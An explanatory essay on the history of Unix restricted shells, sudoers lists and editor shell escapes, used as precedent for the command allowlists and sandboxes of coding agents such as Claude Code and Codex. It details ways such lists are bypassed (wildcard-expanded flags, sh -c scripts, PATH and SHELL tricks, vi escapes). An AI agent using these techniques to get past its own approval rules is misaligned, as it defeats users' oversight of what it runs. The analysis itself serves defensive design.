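# Restricted shells and sudoers command lists as precedents for command allowlisting

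## How a command list decides what may run

A command list is a set of rules that determines which commands a person or program may run on a computer. Administrators of Unix and related systems such as Linux and macOS have kept such lists for more than forty years, usually to let an operator clear the printer queue or a customer copy files without giving either of them full access to the machine. Some administrators used a restricted shell, a command interpreter with certain features switched off. Others used sudo, a program that runs a command with another user's rights if a file called sudoers permits it. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run commands on a programmer's computer, have revived the idea. The software around the model keeps an approval list of commands that the agent may run without asking its user.

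Restricted shells and sudoers command lists both check a command before it runs. The command changes form several times between the request and execution, so how much the check can catch depends on when it happens.

### From a typed line to a running program

A shell is the program that reads command lines and starts other programs. Bash, the shell that the GNU project publishes and the usual one on Linux, can stand for the rest. Suppose a directory holds the files `app.log`, `db.log` and `notes.txt`, and someone there types:

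```
grep "disk full" *.log > found.txt
```

The program `grep` searches files for a phrase. This line searches every file whose name ends in `.log` for the words "disk full" and stores the matching lines in `found.txt`. GNU's *Shell Operation* lists seven steps the shell takes to run such a line, from reading the input to collecting the program's exit status.

After reading the line, Bash breaks it into words and operators. The double quotes keep `"disk full"` together as one word despite the space. According to GNU's *Double Quotes*, the dollar sign, the backquote and the backslash keep their special meaning inside double quotes, so Bash would still replace a variable there with its value. Bash then parses the words into commands. Here there is only one, but a semicolon or `&&` in the middle would have made two.

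Bash then performs its expansions. It treats an unquoted word that contains `*`, `?` or `[` as a pattern and replaces it with a sorted list of matching file names (GNU's *Filename Expansion* gives the rule and its exceptions). Here, `*.log` becomes two words. If no file had matched, Bash would by default have left the word unchanged, and `grep` would have looked for a file literally named `*.log`. After the expansions, the shell removes the quotation marks. It also opens `found.txt` itself, directs the program's output there, and drops `>` and the file name from the arguments.

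| Stage | What the line has become |
|---|---|
| As typed | `grep "disk full" *.log > found.txt` |
| Words and operators | `grep` · `"disk full"` · `*.log` · `>` · `found.txt` |
| After filename expansion | `grep` · `"disk full"` · `app.log` · `db.log`, with the redirection still pending |
| After quote removal and redirection | `grep` · `disk full` · `app.log` · `db.log` |

Finally the shell hands the result to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which starts programs and controls their access to files. It does so through a system call (a request from a program to the kernel) named `execve`. According to Ubuntu's *execve*, the call takes the path of a program file, an array of strings known as the argument vector, and a second array of strings known as the environment. For the example the first two are:

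```
path:    /usr/bin/grep
argv[0]: grep
argv[1]: disk full
argv[2]: app.log
argv[3]: db.log
```

The vector no longer contains the quotation marks, the wildcard or the `>`. Many different lines would have produced the same vector, including one that spelled out both file names. The same line can also produce a different vector in another directory, which is a bigger problem for anyone judging a command in advance. A file whose name begins with a hyphen may even look exactly like an option, because the program receives bare strings with no record of where they came from. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs a built-in set of read-only commands without a prompt, but in manual mode it prompts for `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` when the line contains an unquoted wildcard, since the wildcard could expand to a flag such as `-delete`.

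The table also omits how `grep` became `/usr/bin/grep`. When a command name contains no slash, Bash looks first for a shell function of that name, then for a command built into the shell, and then in the directories listed in the variable PATH, according to GNU's *Command Search and Execution*. If the name contains a slash, Bash skips the search. Either way, it sets argument 0 to the name as given, so a vector that begins with `grep` could refer to any executable file called `grep`, in any directory. A list that permits the bare word therefore permits whichever `grep` Bash finds through PATH, and a user who can edit PATH, or add files to a directory early in it, can change which program runs. Sudoers rules avoid this by giving the full path.

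The rest of what the program receives is its environment, a set of `key=value` strings called environment variables, which a process normally passes on to the programs it starts. PATH is one of these variables. Others affect how some programs behave. For example, PAGER names the program that displays long output, and VISUAL names the user's editor. Two runs with identical paths and argument vectors can therefore do different things. On most systems, a few variables, many of them beginning with `LD_`, can also influence which library code a program loads.

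### Root and sudo

Every Unix process runs as some user, and the kernel checks that user against a file's permissions before letting the process open the file. The kernel skips nearly all of these checks for one account, called root or the superuser. Installing software and restarting services generally require root. If an administrator gives a colleague the root password to restart one service, the colleague can also do anything else root can do.

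Putting `sudo` in front of a command runs it as another user, by default root, if the sudoers file allows it. Sudo can do this because of the set-user-ID bit, which can be set on a program file. When a process executes such a file through `execve`, the kernel normally gives the process the effective identity of the file's owner. Root owns the sudo file, which has this bit set, so sudo starts with root's rights no matter who calls it, and only its own policy code limits how the caller can use them. That code normally asks for the caller's own password, looks the request up in sudoers, and logs the attempt whether or not it succeeds.

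Arch Linux's *sudoers(5)* contains a typical entry:

```
dgb boulder = (operator) /bin/ls, /bin/kill, /usr/bin/lprm
```

The sudoers entry lets the user dgb run three programs as the user operator on the machine boulder. Because the entry lists no arguments after the paths, dgb may run the programs with any arguments.

What happens if someone puts `sudo` in front of the `grep` line? The shell does all of its own work first. It expands the wildcard, removes the quotes and opens `found.txt`, and it does these things with the caller's rights. Sudo then receives `grep`, `disk full`, `app.log` and `db.log` as finished strings. This ordering explains an oddity in the examples of Miller's *sudo(8)* (2025), the manual page for sudo by the program's main author. To measure the disk usage of home directories and write the result to a protected place, the page recommends:

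```
sudo sh -c "cd /home ; du -s * | sort -rn > USAGE"
```

Here the quotes keep the user's shell from interpreting the wildcard, the pipe and the `>`, so a second shell, running as root, interprets them instead. For this command, sudo gets a vector of three entries, `sh`, `-c` and one long string. The string is a line of shell text containing several commands, and sudo does not parse it. A check on the argument vector therefore loses most of its advantage over a check on text when the program is a shell.

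### Allowlists and denylists

An allowlist permits only the commands it names, while a denylist permits everything except the commands it names. They differ most in how they handle commands that nobody considered when writing the list. An allowlist blocks them, so a user who needs a harmless one complains and gets it added, whereas a denylist lets them run and nobody notices the omission.

Sudo can filter environment variables with either an allowlist or a denylist. By default, the `env_reset` option is on, and sudo starts the command with a new, minimal environment, adding variables from the user's environment only if the configuration permits them. If an administrator turns the option off, sudo passes on every variable except those the configuration rules out. Arch Linux recommends the default on the ground that nobody can block all the potentially dangerous variables.

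The same reasoning favours allowlists for commands, though less clearly. Dropping a variable usually does little harm, but dropping a program may make the work impossible, so the allowlist grows. Every program on it comes with all of its options and features, and a single program can undo the restrictions the rest of the list imposes. Many real lists also mix allowlisting with denylisting: sudoers accepts exclusions among its permissions, and Claude Code has separate deny, ask and allow rules, which it applies in that order.

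### Text, argument vector, behaviour

A check can inspect the text of a shell line, the argument vector, or what the running program then does.

A restricted shell has the advantage that it both checks and interprets the command text, so the check and the interpretation cannot disagree. It refuses certain features, such as changing directory or naming a program by its path. It mostly relies on PATH to determine which programs can run, so the command list is in effect the contents of a few directories. GNU therefore advises anyone who uses Bash's restricted mode to set PATH so that it reaches only a few verified commands, and to clear variables like VISUAL and PAGER. The restrictions apply only to the shell itself, not to the programs it starts. If a permitted command is a shell script, Bash turns the restrictions off in the shell that runs it.

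Sudo checks the program's path and its arguments after the shell has expanded any wildcards in the user's command line, so it doesn't have to predict the expansion.

Coding agents differ in what they compare with their rules. Claude Code compares the text of the line, after splitting it at separators such as `&&` and `|`. A separate program, the shell, later runs the line, so Claude Code has to predict how the shell will read it. When Claude Code cannot fully parse a line, it asks for approval instead of treating the line as read-only. OpenAI's Codex compares a list of arguments, of the kind that a program passes to the kernel, with a pattern. But agents often call a shell with a whole script as a single argument, like `sh -c` in the sudo example. Codex checks the commands in that script separately only if the script is a simple chain of plain words, without variables or wildcards.

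Neither a command's text nor its argument vector shows what a program will do once it runs. The vector `vi notes.txt` is the same whether the user corrects a spelling mistake or starts a shell from inside the editor. The kernel, however, handles each request to open a file or start a program, and can refuse it. An early tool that people used for this purpose is `chroot`, a system call that makes one directory appear to a process and all its children as the whole file system. It was a poor fit because, according to Arch Linux, the call only changes how the kernel looks up path names and was not intended for security. A modern sandbox uses the operating system to limit access to files, network and processes, whatever the command's text. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* explains that Claude Code evaluates permission rules inside its own process before a tool runs,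 whereas the kernel enforces the sandbox on a command and all its child processes. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation also describes two separate controls, a sandbox that limits what the agent can touch and an approval policy that determines when it must stop and ask.

### The most a permitted command can do

It is useful to ask of any of these systems how much a command could do once it passes the check. That depends on the program's features, whose rights it runs with and any limits the kernel imposes, not on what the rule's author intended.

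dgb's entry only lets him list any directory that operator can read, end operator's processes, and remove print jobs. If a rule let him run `grep` as root with any arguments, he could read every file on the machine, including the one that holds the password hashes, even though `grep` neither changes files nor starts other programs. An editor would be much more dangerous, because most editors have a command that starts a shell, and Miller warns that sudo's policy does not cover what the user then types there. Without further measures, a rule meant to let somebody correct one configuration file as root therefore gives them full root access.

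The check can also pass a file whose contents change afterwards. If a rule permits a script, the kernel starts the interpreter named on the script's first line and gives it the script's path. The interpreter then runs whatever the file contains at that moment. No rule can limit what a file does if the user can modify it or write to its directory, so Miller advises administrators never to let users run such a file through sudo.

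A coding agent usually has no root rights, but it ordinarily runs with the rights of the programmer who started it, which can be enough to delete years of work or read the keys to other machines. A sandbox limits the damage a command can do, but allowing a command may raise that limit again. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the company's own configuration, in which rules let common benign commands run outside the sandbox without approval. Those commands can again do whatever their programs can do with the programmer's rights.

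The question is deliberately harsh because it ignores how likely the worst case is. A trusted colleague who may run an editor as root will probably just edit the file, and the log will show that he ran the editor. A list that fails the test can still prevent accidents, such as a mistyped command or an agent picking a destructive shortcut, but it can't be relied on to stop a user who is trying to get past it.

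## The Unix restricted shell and the argument over it, 1979 to 1989

Unix users were already arguing in the early 1980s about whether a command list could hold against someone determined to get past it. The list in that case was a directory of permitted programs, and a restricted shell kept the user to it. AT&T shipped such a shell with its Unix systems under the name `rsh`. (Berkeley's version of Unix, BSD, used the same name for a remote shell, which runs commands on another machine and has nothing to do with restriction.)

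### Four prohibitions and a login script

UNIX System III's *rsh(1)* (1980), a manual page that AT&T dated 16 May 1980, describes a shell identical to the ordinary one, `sh`, except that it refuses four things:

- changing directory with `cd`
- setting the variable PATH
- running a command whose name contains a `/`
- sending output to a file with `>` or `>>`

AT&T gave no reasons for the restrictions, but they can be inferred. PATH in effect holds the command list, so a user who could reset it could add the system's own directories, and one who could use slashes could bypass it by typing `/bin/sh`, which starts an ordinary shell. The ban on `cd` matters because PATH then often included the current directory, so moving into `/bin` would have made everything there available. Output redirection would have let a user create a new program by writing commands to a file.

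At login, `rsh` runs `.profile`, a file of shell commands in the user's home directory. It runs the file with all the powers of `sh` and applies its four prohibitions, including the one on setting PATH, only afterwards. The administrator therefore uses `.profile` to set PATH and to move the user to a working directory, which AT&T thought should probably not be the login directory. According to AT&T, whoever writes `.profile` has complete control over what the user does, but this is true only as long as the user can't edit the file.

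The user is also briefly in an unrestricted shell at login. Pressing the interrupt key while `.profile` runs brings back the prompt in `sh` but makes `rsh` exit at once. In *Does 4.1BSD have a restricted shell?*, a discussion on Usenet (the message boards that Unix sites passed among themselves), Guy Harris (1983) wondered why AT&T had not simply disabled interrupts. The exit keeps the user from reaching an unrestricted prompt. When someone on Usenet recommended ending an ordinary user's `.profile` with `exec sh -r`, which replaces the running shell with a restricted one, Buck replied that a persistent user could escape by holding down the interrupt key. An ordinary shell runs `.profile` in that case, so the user only has to stop it before the last line.

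As in Bash's restricted mode, scripts run without the restrictions, because `rsh` hands them to `sh`. AT&T intended this so that an administrator could offer a small menu of scripts that each use the full shell for one job. But a user who can write a script and run it by name also has the full shell. The scheme therefore depends on the stated assumption that the user does not have write and execute permission in the same directory.

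Taken literally, this condition is so strict that a user who met it everywhere could create no files. Execute permission on a directory is permission to reach the files inside, and creating a file there takes both write and execute permission. Administrators presumably settled for something looser, such as denying write access to the directories on PATH and keeping the execute bit off the user's own files, but `rsh` checks neither.

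Some systems added `red`, a restricted version of the line editor `ed`. According to Harris, it would not run Unix commands or access any file with a slash in its name. AT&T's `ed` also became restricted if the environment variable SHELL was exactly `/bin/rsh`, so a user who could change that variable could restore the ordinary editor.

### Most of it was in Version 7

Harris had examined the shell in Version 7, the Unix release of 1979, and found that it already contained most of `rsh`. Of the four prohibitions, it lacked only the one on setting PATH. He believed the intent was for `.profile` to declare PATH read-only.

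Others in the thread found the same code on Berkeley's systems. Goldfarb (1983) reported that the shell distributed with 4.1BSD contained it, and that one extra line in the source file `main.c` would switch it on. kalash (1983) had discovered the option `-r` and thought the resulting shell almost useless because he could still change PATH, even though it refused programs whose names began with a slash. As far as he could tell, nobody had documented the feature. Leo de Wit (1988), in *Restricted shell (was Re: rsh environment)*, reported finding it on Ultrix, a Unix for Digital's VAX computers. After he typed `set -r`, the shell refused `cd` and `/bin/ls` but still ran plain `ls`. That fits what Harris had read in the source, although de Wit did not try to set PATH.

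System III built in the PATH rule, so administrators could no longer forget it, but they could still make many other mistakes. Goldfarb, for instance, advised setting PATH to the restricted user's home directory or to another directory without dangerous programs. Using the home directory breaks AT&T's assumption if the user can write to it, as users normally can. Any script the user saves there and manages to mark as executable will then run under the ordinary shell.

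### The question of 1984

Zimmermann (1984) asked in *Is the restricted shell really secure?* whether `rsh` was secure against Unix wizards who logged in over the network or only good for controlling beginner students.

Paul McFerrin (1984), of AT&T Consumer Products, replied in the same thread that `rsh` could be secure if the administrator followed certain guidelines. PATH should include a directory that holds only the permitted commands, and should leave out the standard directories. The user should have no access to that directory, presumably meaning write access, since the user must be able to run the commands in it. `.profile` should set the important variables, including SHELL, and make them read-only if necessary. The permitted commands should also check their own arguments, for example for a leading `/` or `../`. This last guideline is necessary because System III's rule about slashes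 covers only command names, so `rsh` refuses `/bin/cat notes` but allows `cat /etc/passwd`.

Henry Spencer (1984), of the University of Toronto, replied with a remark he attributed to Dennis Ritchie, one of the two creators of Unix. Ritchie had been heard to say, roughly, that nobody can build a secure restricted shell by taking things out of the regular one: "Every one of those I've seen, I've broken." Spencer was almost certain that McFerrin's shell had been built this way. The System III manual page supports this, since it describes `rsh` as just a link to `sh`, the same program under a second name.

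The remark is hearsay, and it doesn't include how Ritchie broke those shells or how their administrators had set them up. It still points to the main weakness in McFerrin's position. His guidelines cover the directory of commands, the variables and the arguments, which all surround the shell, so they don't help if the shell's own language is enough to do damage.

Bruce Freeman's *Restricted shells (or how to keep awake at night)* (1984) describes his experience with a restricted shell at the University of Toronto, which ran Unix on an IBM 3033 mainframe for its first-year students. Staff had made the shell by cutting pieces out of `/bin/sh`. Freeman compared the early versions to posting the superuser password on every wall in the city. Students found holes, the staff plugged them, and after about a year the shell was fairly solid.

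Then the staff changed the restricted shell so that students could run programs in their own directories. The students wrote in Turing, which gave them no access to Unix system calls, so their programs seemed safe. Shell scripts were the danger, and the staff tried to make sure that no student could write to a file with its execute bit on. They had not thought of `cp .`, which copied the current directory as if it were a file and gave the copy the directory's permissions, normally including write and execute. Students could then fill the copy with commands and run it under the unrestricted shell. Nobody checking a list of commands for ways to start a shell would have picked out `cp`. The staff modified `cp` too.

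Freeman concluded that an administrator is much better off running the real shell, with good passwords for root and for the users in the group `bin`, than relying on a restricted one. He also reported that his site had had no security problems in well over 18 months. The `cp` problem appears to fall within that period, so he must have been counting actual harm, not holes. His users were first-year students, and by then the shell blocked little except absolute paths. His record suggests that a loose restricted shell may be enough for beginners, the less demanding half of Zimmermann's question, but it is no evidence that one would stop a wizard.

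### McFerrin's wrapper and the paths it misses

McFerrin included a script for checking arguments. It takes advantage of the rule that `rsh` gives scripts to the ordinary shell. Without its error message and a branch that does nothing, the core is:

```
for arg in $*
do
    case $arg in
    /*|../)  exit 255 ;;
    esac
done
exec $0 $*
```

The administrator saves the script in the restricted directory and links it under the names `ls`, `cat` and `diff`. When the user types `cat notes`, the shell finds the script through PATH. The script first sets its own PATH to the standard directories, then checks the arguments one at a time. If an argument matches the pattern, the script prints an error and stops. If none matches, `exec $0 $*` replaces the script with the program whose name the user typed (`$0`) and passes on the arguments (`$*`). The standard directories come first in the new PATH,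 so the shell now finds the real `cat`.

The pattern has two alternatives, separated by `|`. The first, `/*`, matches any argument that begins with a slash. The second, `../`, contains no wildcard, so it matches only the exact argument `../`. McFerrin's guideline concerned arguments *beginning* with `../`, so he evidently meant `../*`, and the asterisk may have been lost. Without it, `cat ../notes` passes. A path that repeats `../` enough times to reach the top of the file system also passes, and from there it can lead down to any file, which defeats the ban on absolute paths.

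Adding the asterisk would fix only part of the problem. The table compares McFerrin's pattern with a stricter one, `*/*|*..*`, which rejects any argument containing a slash or two dots in a row.

| Argument | Leads to | `/*\|../` | `*/*\|*..*` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/etc/passwd` | the password file | refuses | refuses |
| `../` | the parent directory | refuses | refuses |
| `..` | the parent directory | misses | refuses |
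| `../notes` | a file in the parent directory | misses | refuses |
| `..//notes` | the same file | misses | refuses |
| `./../notes` | the same file | misses | refuses |
| `drafts/../../notes` | the same file, by way of a subdirectory | misses | refuses |
| `--to-file=/etc/passwd` | the password file, through an option of today's GNU `diff` | misses | refuses |
| `shortcut` | wherever a symbolic link of that name points | misses | misses |

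The user didn't even need to type the two dots, because shells of the time expanded the `.*` in `ls .*` to every name in the directory that began with a dot, including `..`. Steven Kramer (1984) warned about the doubled slash in the same thread. Most Unix systems treat a run of slashes as a single one, so a check that doesn't do the same will go wrong. His example was `//..`, which McFerrin's script happens to catch because it begins with a slash.

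A stricter wrapper for a current system could look like this:

```
#!/bin/sh
for arg
do
    case $arg in
    */*|*..*)
        echo "$arg: not allowed here" 1>&2
        exit 255 ;;
    esac
done
case $0 in
*/ls)    exec /bin/ls "$@" ;;
*/cat)   exec /bin/cat "$@" ;;
*/diff)  exec /usr/bin/diff "$@" ;;
esac
```

Besides the pattern, the new version changes how arguments are passed and how programs are named. McFerrin's unquoted `$*` makes the shell split and expand the arguments again, so a file called `my notes` is treated as two files. `for arg` and `"$@"` keep the arguments exactly as they arrived, so the program gets the same strings that the script checked. The new version also names each real program by its full path, because on a current system a script that begins with `#!` has its own full path in `$0`, and `exec $0` would start the wrapper again, endlessly.

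This strict pattern also stops the user from opening files in subdirectories, such as `drafts/notes`. An administrator who wants to permit subdirectories can use `/*|..|../*|*/..|*/../*` instead. That handles the ordinary paths in the table but misses the `--to-file` option, because the path there doesn't start the argument. Neither pattern detects when a harmless-looking name is a symbolic link, a small file that redirects the kernel to another path.

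Neither version stops `cat < /etc/passwd` either, because System III's `rsh` bans output redirection but not input redirection. The shell performs the redirection before it starts the wrapper, so the wrapper receives no arguments to refuse.

Ray Clark (1983), in *Secure Shell* (no relation to the later network protocol), had avoided that gap by checking each path when a program tried to use it. He modified the Version 6 shell and a directory of safe commands so that their system calls went through his own routines. These accepted paths that started with the login directory, paths in the directory of safe commands, and relative paths without `..`. The shell used the same routines, so they would also have checked files opened by redirection. As he described the rules, though, the ban on `..` applied only to relative paths, so a path that started with the login directory and then left it through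 `..` might have been accepted. He used the system for lab practicals and left out `ln` and all development tools. Users could then get a program without his checks only by typing it in as machine code, which he considered far-fetched.

Bruner (1984), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggested in the 1984 thread that file permissions could confine the user. The administrator puts the user's home directory inside another directory that only root may enter. Attempts to leave through `..` then fail, however the user spells the path, because the kernel enforces the permissions instead of matching the path against a pattern. Dalva (1984) objected that `cd /` would still lead out, and that the user might not be able to get into the home directory at login. `rsh` refuses `cd`, but a permitted program can still open an absolute path without going through the locked directory. To prevent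 this, an administrator would have to change what `/` means for the user, as `chroot` does.

### A login with no commands

In *Restricted shell isn't!*, Randal Schwartz (1989) recalled an article from about four years earlier, which he thought Brian Kernighan of Bell Labs had posted. Its author and a colleague had received a login on another Bell Labs machine, with `rsh` as the shell and an empty home directory they could not write to. PATH was also empty, so there were no permitted programs. They said they had become root in under an hour.

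The two men used only the shell's own language, which can read a line of text into a variable, repeat an action in a loop, and take input from a file with `<`, all without an outside program. They had the shell read the password file line by line and try to run each line as a command. Every line contained slashes, so `rsh` refused each one and printed it in an error message, which displayed the complete file on the screen. In those years the file included the encrypted passwords, and Schwartz left the rest to "standard break-in techniques".

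This account is second-hand. Schwartz was unsure of the attribution, called his summary of the article's conclusion a very bad paraphrase, and asked whether anyone could find the original. The claim about root in under an hour has no other support. The trick is easier to believe, because none of the four prohibitions of 1980 blocks it. The System V Release 2 wording, as quoted by Wolf Paul (1988), is slightly broader. It forbids "specifying path or command names containing /", which could be read as covering input files, but the trick would still reveal any file in the current directory.

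Schwartz's story supports Ritchie's remark better than anything else in these discussions. No permitted program was to blame, and McFerrin's guidelines about the command directory would not have helped. The two men gained the ability to read files open to every user on the machine. File permissions could have prevented that, and Unix systems now keep the encrypted passwords in a file that ordinary users cannot read.

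The trick also depended on IFS, the variable that holds the characters at which the shell splits text into words. The two men emptied it so that the shell would treat each line as a single word. In *"Webster's Second on the Head of a Pin"?* (2025), Douglas McIlroy, who headed the Bell Labs department where Unix began, puts IFS at the top of the shell features that horrified his colleague Jim Reeds. For a high-security version of Unix, Reeds removed almost everything from the administrators' shell, called `nosh`, the no-shell shell. He removed far more than `rsh` did. The system also did not depend on its shells for security, since the ordinary `/bin/sh` could not override its secrecy rules.

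### Typing `sh`

Careless setups were much easier to escape. In the thread that de Wit's Ultrix session had started, Lyndon Nerenberg (1988) of Athabasca University posted a transcript in which he started a restricted shell with `sh -r` and typed `cd ..`, which the shell blocked. He then typed `sh` and tried `cd ..` again, and it worked.

None of the four prohibitions stopped him from running `sh`. The name contains no slash, and PATH still included the standard directories, so the restricted shell found the program and started it. The new process ran the same program file as the restricted shell, but it had started without `-r` and under the name `sh`, so it applied no restrictions.

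Paul De Bra (1988), posting from an AT&T research address, objected that `rsh` should be used only with a small set of programs in a special directory and a PATH that led only there. He also claimed, without explanation, that `rsh` would find `/bin/sh` even with `/bin` missing from PATH. He may have been thinking of the way `rsh` calls `sh` to run scripts. Chet Ramey (2025), who maintains Bash, took a similar view in a reply to Rik Farrow. Farrow remembered restricted accounts on an AT&T machine that were fine until the user ran `su`, the command for switching to another account, and got a root shell. Ramey called that an administrator's problem, because setting up a restricted shell includes creating the directory of necessary programs and pointing PATH at it.

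Nerenberg saw two ways to repair the shell. The administrator could install a version of `sh` that was always restricted, ahead of the normal one in PATH, or disable the `sh` command inside the restricted shell. He warned that either change makes scripts act strangely. This follows from AT&T's design, in which a menu of scripts depends on an ordinary shell to run them. Becker (1989) pointed out that some versions already kept a newly started `sh` restricted if the variable SHELL ended in `rsh`, and made that variable read-only. Nerenberg (1989) confirmed this for System V Release 3 but had not seen it working in anything earlier. In that release, a shell that a permitted program started through the usual library functions also stayed restricted. Nerenberg still knew ways out. Users could manipulate IFS, and anyone who could write to a directory and produce a binary file could run it. They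 could produce the file with the editor Emacs instead of a compiler, a route that Clark had thought far-fetched in 1983 but that was now ordinary advice.

Nerenberg blamed the standard Unix tools more than `rsh`. An administrator can leave out `cat`, but `dd`, a program for copying data, can also display files, and Emacs can do both. Restricted accounts for reading Usenet news need an editor for writing replies, and few editors check with the shell whether the user may save a file in a given place. He thought `chroot` helped but required more administration. The alternative was to write a program with only the functions the job required.

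At about the same time, De Bra wrote that the restricted shell was "dying away" because people could bypass it so easily. He declined to describe a method, saying his readers had enough imagination to find one. He offered no figures for the decline, and later shells such as Bash kept a restricted mode. He gave a fuller reason a few days later in a reply to Nerenberg. He wrote that the permitted programs must not include shells, mail programs or editors, with the possible exception of `red`, and ended the list with several et ceteras. After those exclusions, he wrote, it is very difficult to find a useful set of commands that does not let the user break out.

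## Shell escapes from editors, and a vi confined by chroot

Editors were on De Bra's list of programs to keep out of a restricted account, but many users needed one. Reineri (1988), in *Security*, raised the problem in the Usenet group for Xenix, Microsoft's version of Unix. He ran a public access system in Tennessee and wanted to let callers read news and mail. He gave them a restricted shell and a PATH with a single directory, which held a few commands, including `cat`, `who`, the news reader `vnews` and the full-screen editor `vi`. His users found that they could run shell commands from inside `vnews` or `vi`.

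Programmers had built in these shell escapes so that someone could, for example, compile a program without leaving the editor. In `vi`, `:sh` opens an interactive shell, `:!` runs a single command, and `!` can pass part of the text through a command and replace it with the output. Each time, `vi` itself starts the shell, so the four prohibitions of the user's restricted shell do not apply.

### An editor without the escape

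One remedy was `red`, a restricted version of `ed` with no shell escape. According to Typewritten Software's *red(C)* (1987), a copy of the Xenix manual page, `red` edits files only in the current directory, so `red /etc/passwd` fails unless that directory is `/etc`.

How well `red` restricts a user still depends on the directory the administrator chooses. If the user's `.profile` is in the current directory and the user has write permission for it, the user can edit it with `red`.

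`red` has outlasted most of the systems discussed here. Debian still documents it as part of GNU `ed`, and FreeBSD's `ed` becomes restricted when started as `red`. But `ed` is a line editor, so users select lines by number or pattern and see them only on request. Reineri knew about `red` but hated to confine his users to it.

### Setting SHELL to a harmless program

Administrators who wanted to keep `vi` had a simpler option. The environment variable SHELL names the user's preferred shell, and many programs used it to decide which shell to start. Viduya (1987), in *"special" shells a security hole?*, proposed setting it to a program that does nothing. He would have chosen `/bin/true`, which only reports success, but it was a shell script, and `vi` on his system did not seem to accept a script as a shell. He suggested `/bin/sync` instead, which tells the kernel to write buffered data to disk,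 ignores its arguments and shows the user nothing. If the user then typed `:!ls`, `vi` would run `/bin/sync` with `ls` as an argument, and no listing would appear. Viduya called this a kludge, but a valuable one for sites without the source code of their programs.

It worked only on programs that read SHELL. Viduya knew of no program that offered a shell escape but ignored the variable, and he called any such program antisocial. Two days later Stewart (1987), of Bell Labs, gave a counterexample, the library function `system()`, which programmers use to pass a command line to a shell. It ignored SHELL in Version 7, 4.1BSD and System V Releases 0 and 2, and many commands relied on it, including `/bin/mail`.

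Stewart considered this a source of bugs and security risks. Gwyn (1987) replied that the opposite was true, because `system()` had to behave predictably to avoid creating a security hole. He did not describe the hole, but, for example, if a set-user-ID program owned by root called a `system()` that obeyed SHELL, it would run whatever program the caller had named there, with root's rights.

Elliott (1987), at MIPS, added a practical reason. Command lines passed to `system()` are written for `/bin/sh`, and other shells may interpret them differently. He had already seen this problem in `make`, which builds software by running the shell commands in a file called a makefile. A newer System V version ran those commands with the user's own shell, and many makefiles would break under `csh`, which has a different syntax. His colleagues eventually changed `sh` so that it no longer took SHELL from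 the environment.

Gwyn and Elliott had the better argument. If a well-written program should sometimes ignore SHELL, an administrator cannot rely on the variable as a control. The EDITOR variable poses a similar problem. Smithline (1987) pointed out that some programs start whatever editor it names, so letting users choose their editor was as dangerous as letting them choose their shell.

### Whether the trick worked

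`vi` used the SHELL variable only to initialize its own `shell` setting, which then overrode the variable. Murray (1987) asked what would stop somebody from typing `:set shell=/bin/csh` inside the editor, and nothing would. Later versions of `sh` stayed restricted when SHELL ended in `rsh`, but this did not help because `csh` is a different program without that check.

Posters nevertheless kept reporting that the trick worked for them. At McGill University, der Mouse (1987) had an account that only asked for a computer's name and then ran `dlogin` to log in to it. `dlogin` had a shell escape, but using it only brought up the prompt again. Presumably SHELL named the special program that served as the account's shell, and `dlogin` had no command for changing it.

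In the 1988 discussion that Reineri started, Paul Chamberlain of Tandy recommended an empty SHELL, which he said stopped escapes from most programs. Radley (1988) objected to the word "most" and named `vi` as the exception. Chamberlain (1988) replied that he had just tested `vi` on his system. With SHELL empty, `:sh`, `:!ls` and `!!ls` all failed, and the editor's list of settings showed nothing after `shell=`. Later in the same message, he realized that a user could type in a new value, so his login was not secure.

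His test was accurate, but it covered only users who leave the setting alone. The same correction came up repeatedly. Schwartz (1989), in *Secure (regular) Scripts*, gave it to Nik Simpson, who had used the trick in menu programs and found that it disabled the escapes in most well-behaved software. de Raadt (1988) proposed a small wrapper that starts the real program with `SHELL=/bin/echo`, which has the same weakness when the real program is `vi`. In a later thread, Kamens told someone who suggested a similar wrapper for `vi` to read the earlier messages before posting.

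### A restricted version of every program

Murray thought it a shame that somebody had written `red` and not `rvi`. But he wrote that it would be silly to write a restricted version of every program on the system, and he made up names for a few, including `rgrep`, `rawk` and `rcc`. He suggested finding the source code of a reasonably good editor and patching it for the bulletin board.

Shell escapes were easy to remove from some programs. Terveer noted that `less`, which displays text a page at a time, could be compiled without its shell escape. Few sites had the source code for `vi`, however, so some administrators edited the compiled program. One contributor to *Here's how to stop shell escapes from vi* reported success overwriting the word `shell` in the program file with an empty string. The word could occur twice, once for the setting and once for the command `:shell`, and the abbreviation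 `sh` had to be removed too. The same contributor advised anyone very concerned about security to change an editor's source code instead of patching the compiled program blindly.

Removing shell escapes from `vi` would not have been enough for John Palmer, who ran a conferencing system. He complained that `vi` also let users read in other files, write to other files, and switch to another file. Piziali (1990), in *Editor Security Hole?*, told him to leave `vi` unchanged and restrict its environment, including its user identity, variables and root directory. Piziali argued that all four features, including shell escapes, were useful and harmless in a restricted environment.

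### Fred Buck's `rvi`

Fred Buck had already written a short program on this principle, called `rvi`, and put it in the public domain. It prepares a directory, confines a process to it and runs the ordinary, unmodified `vi` there. Radley had mentioned the program in 1988, when it was available on the online service CompuServe. After Buck's death, Radley (1990) posted the source code, dated October 1988, in *Here's how to stop shell escapes from vi*.

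The administrator first creates this directory, which Buck called the rvi-directory, and puts into it copies of or links to the few files that `vi` needs. The administrator also installs `rvi` as a set-user-ID program owned by root, because only root may call `chroot`. When a user types `rvi notes`, the program does the following:

1. It checks the request. It accepts one file name of at most 14 characters, without a slash. If the file exists, the user must have permission to write to it. If it doesn't, the user must have permission to write to the current directory, and a child process with the user's own rights creates the file.
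2. It makes a hard link to the file in the rvi-directory, under a temporary name such as `btxt1234`. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so a change made under either name changes both.
3. It starts a child process, which moves into the rvi-directory and calls `chroot` to make that directory its root.
4. The child gives up root's rights and takes on the user's own.
5. The child runs the unmodified `vi` on the temporary name.
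6. When the user leaves the editor, the parent process removes the temporary name. The edited text is already in `notes`.

Without its error handling, the child's part is five lines of C, in which `bozodir` is Buck's name for the rvi-directory:

```
chdir(bozodir);
chroot(".");
setgid(getgid());
setuid(getuid());
execl("vi", "vi", strrchr(tempname,'/')+1, 0);
```

`rvi` must make the link before the call to `chroot`, because the user's directory can't be reached afterwards. The child must call `chroot` before it drops root privileges, and must drop them before `vi` starts. The permission check at the beginning matters less than it seems to, because the kernel checks the user's permissions again when `vi` opens the file.

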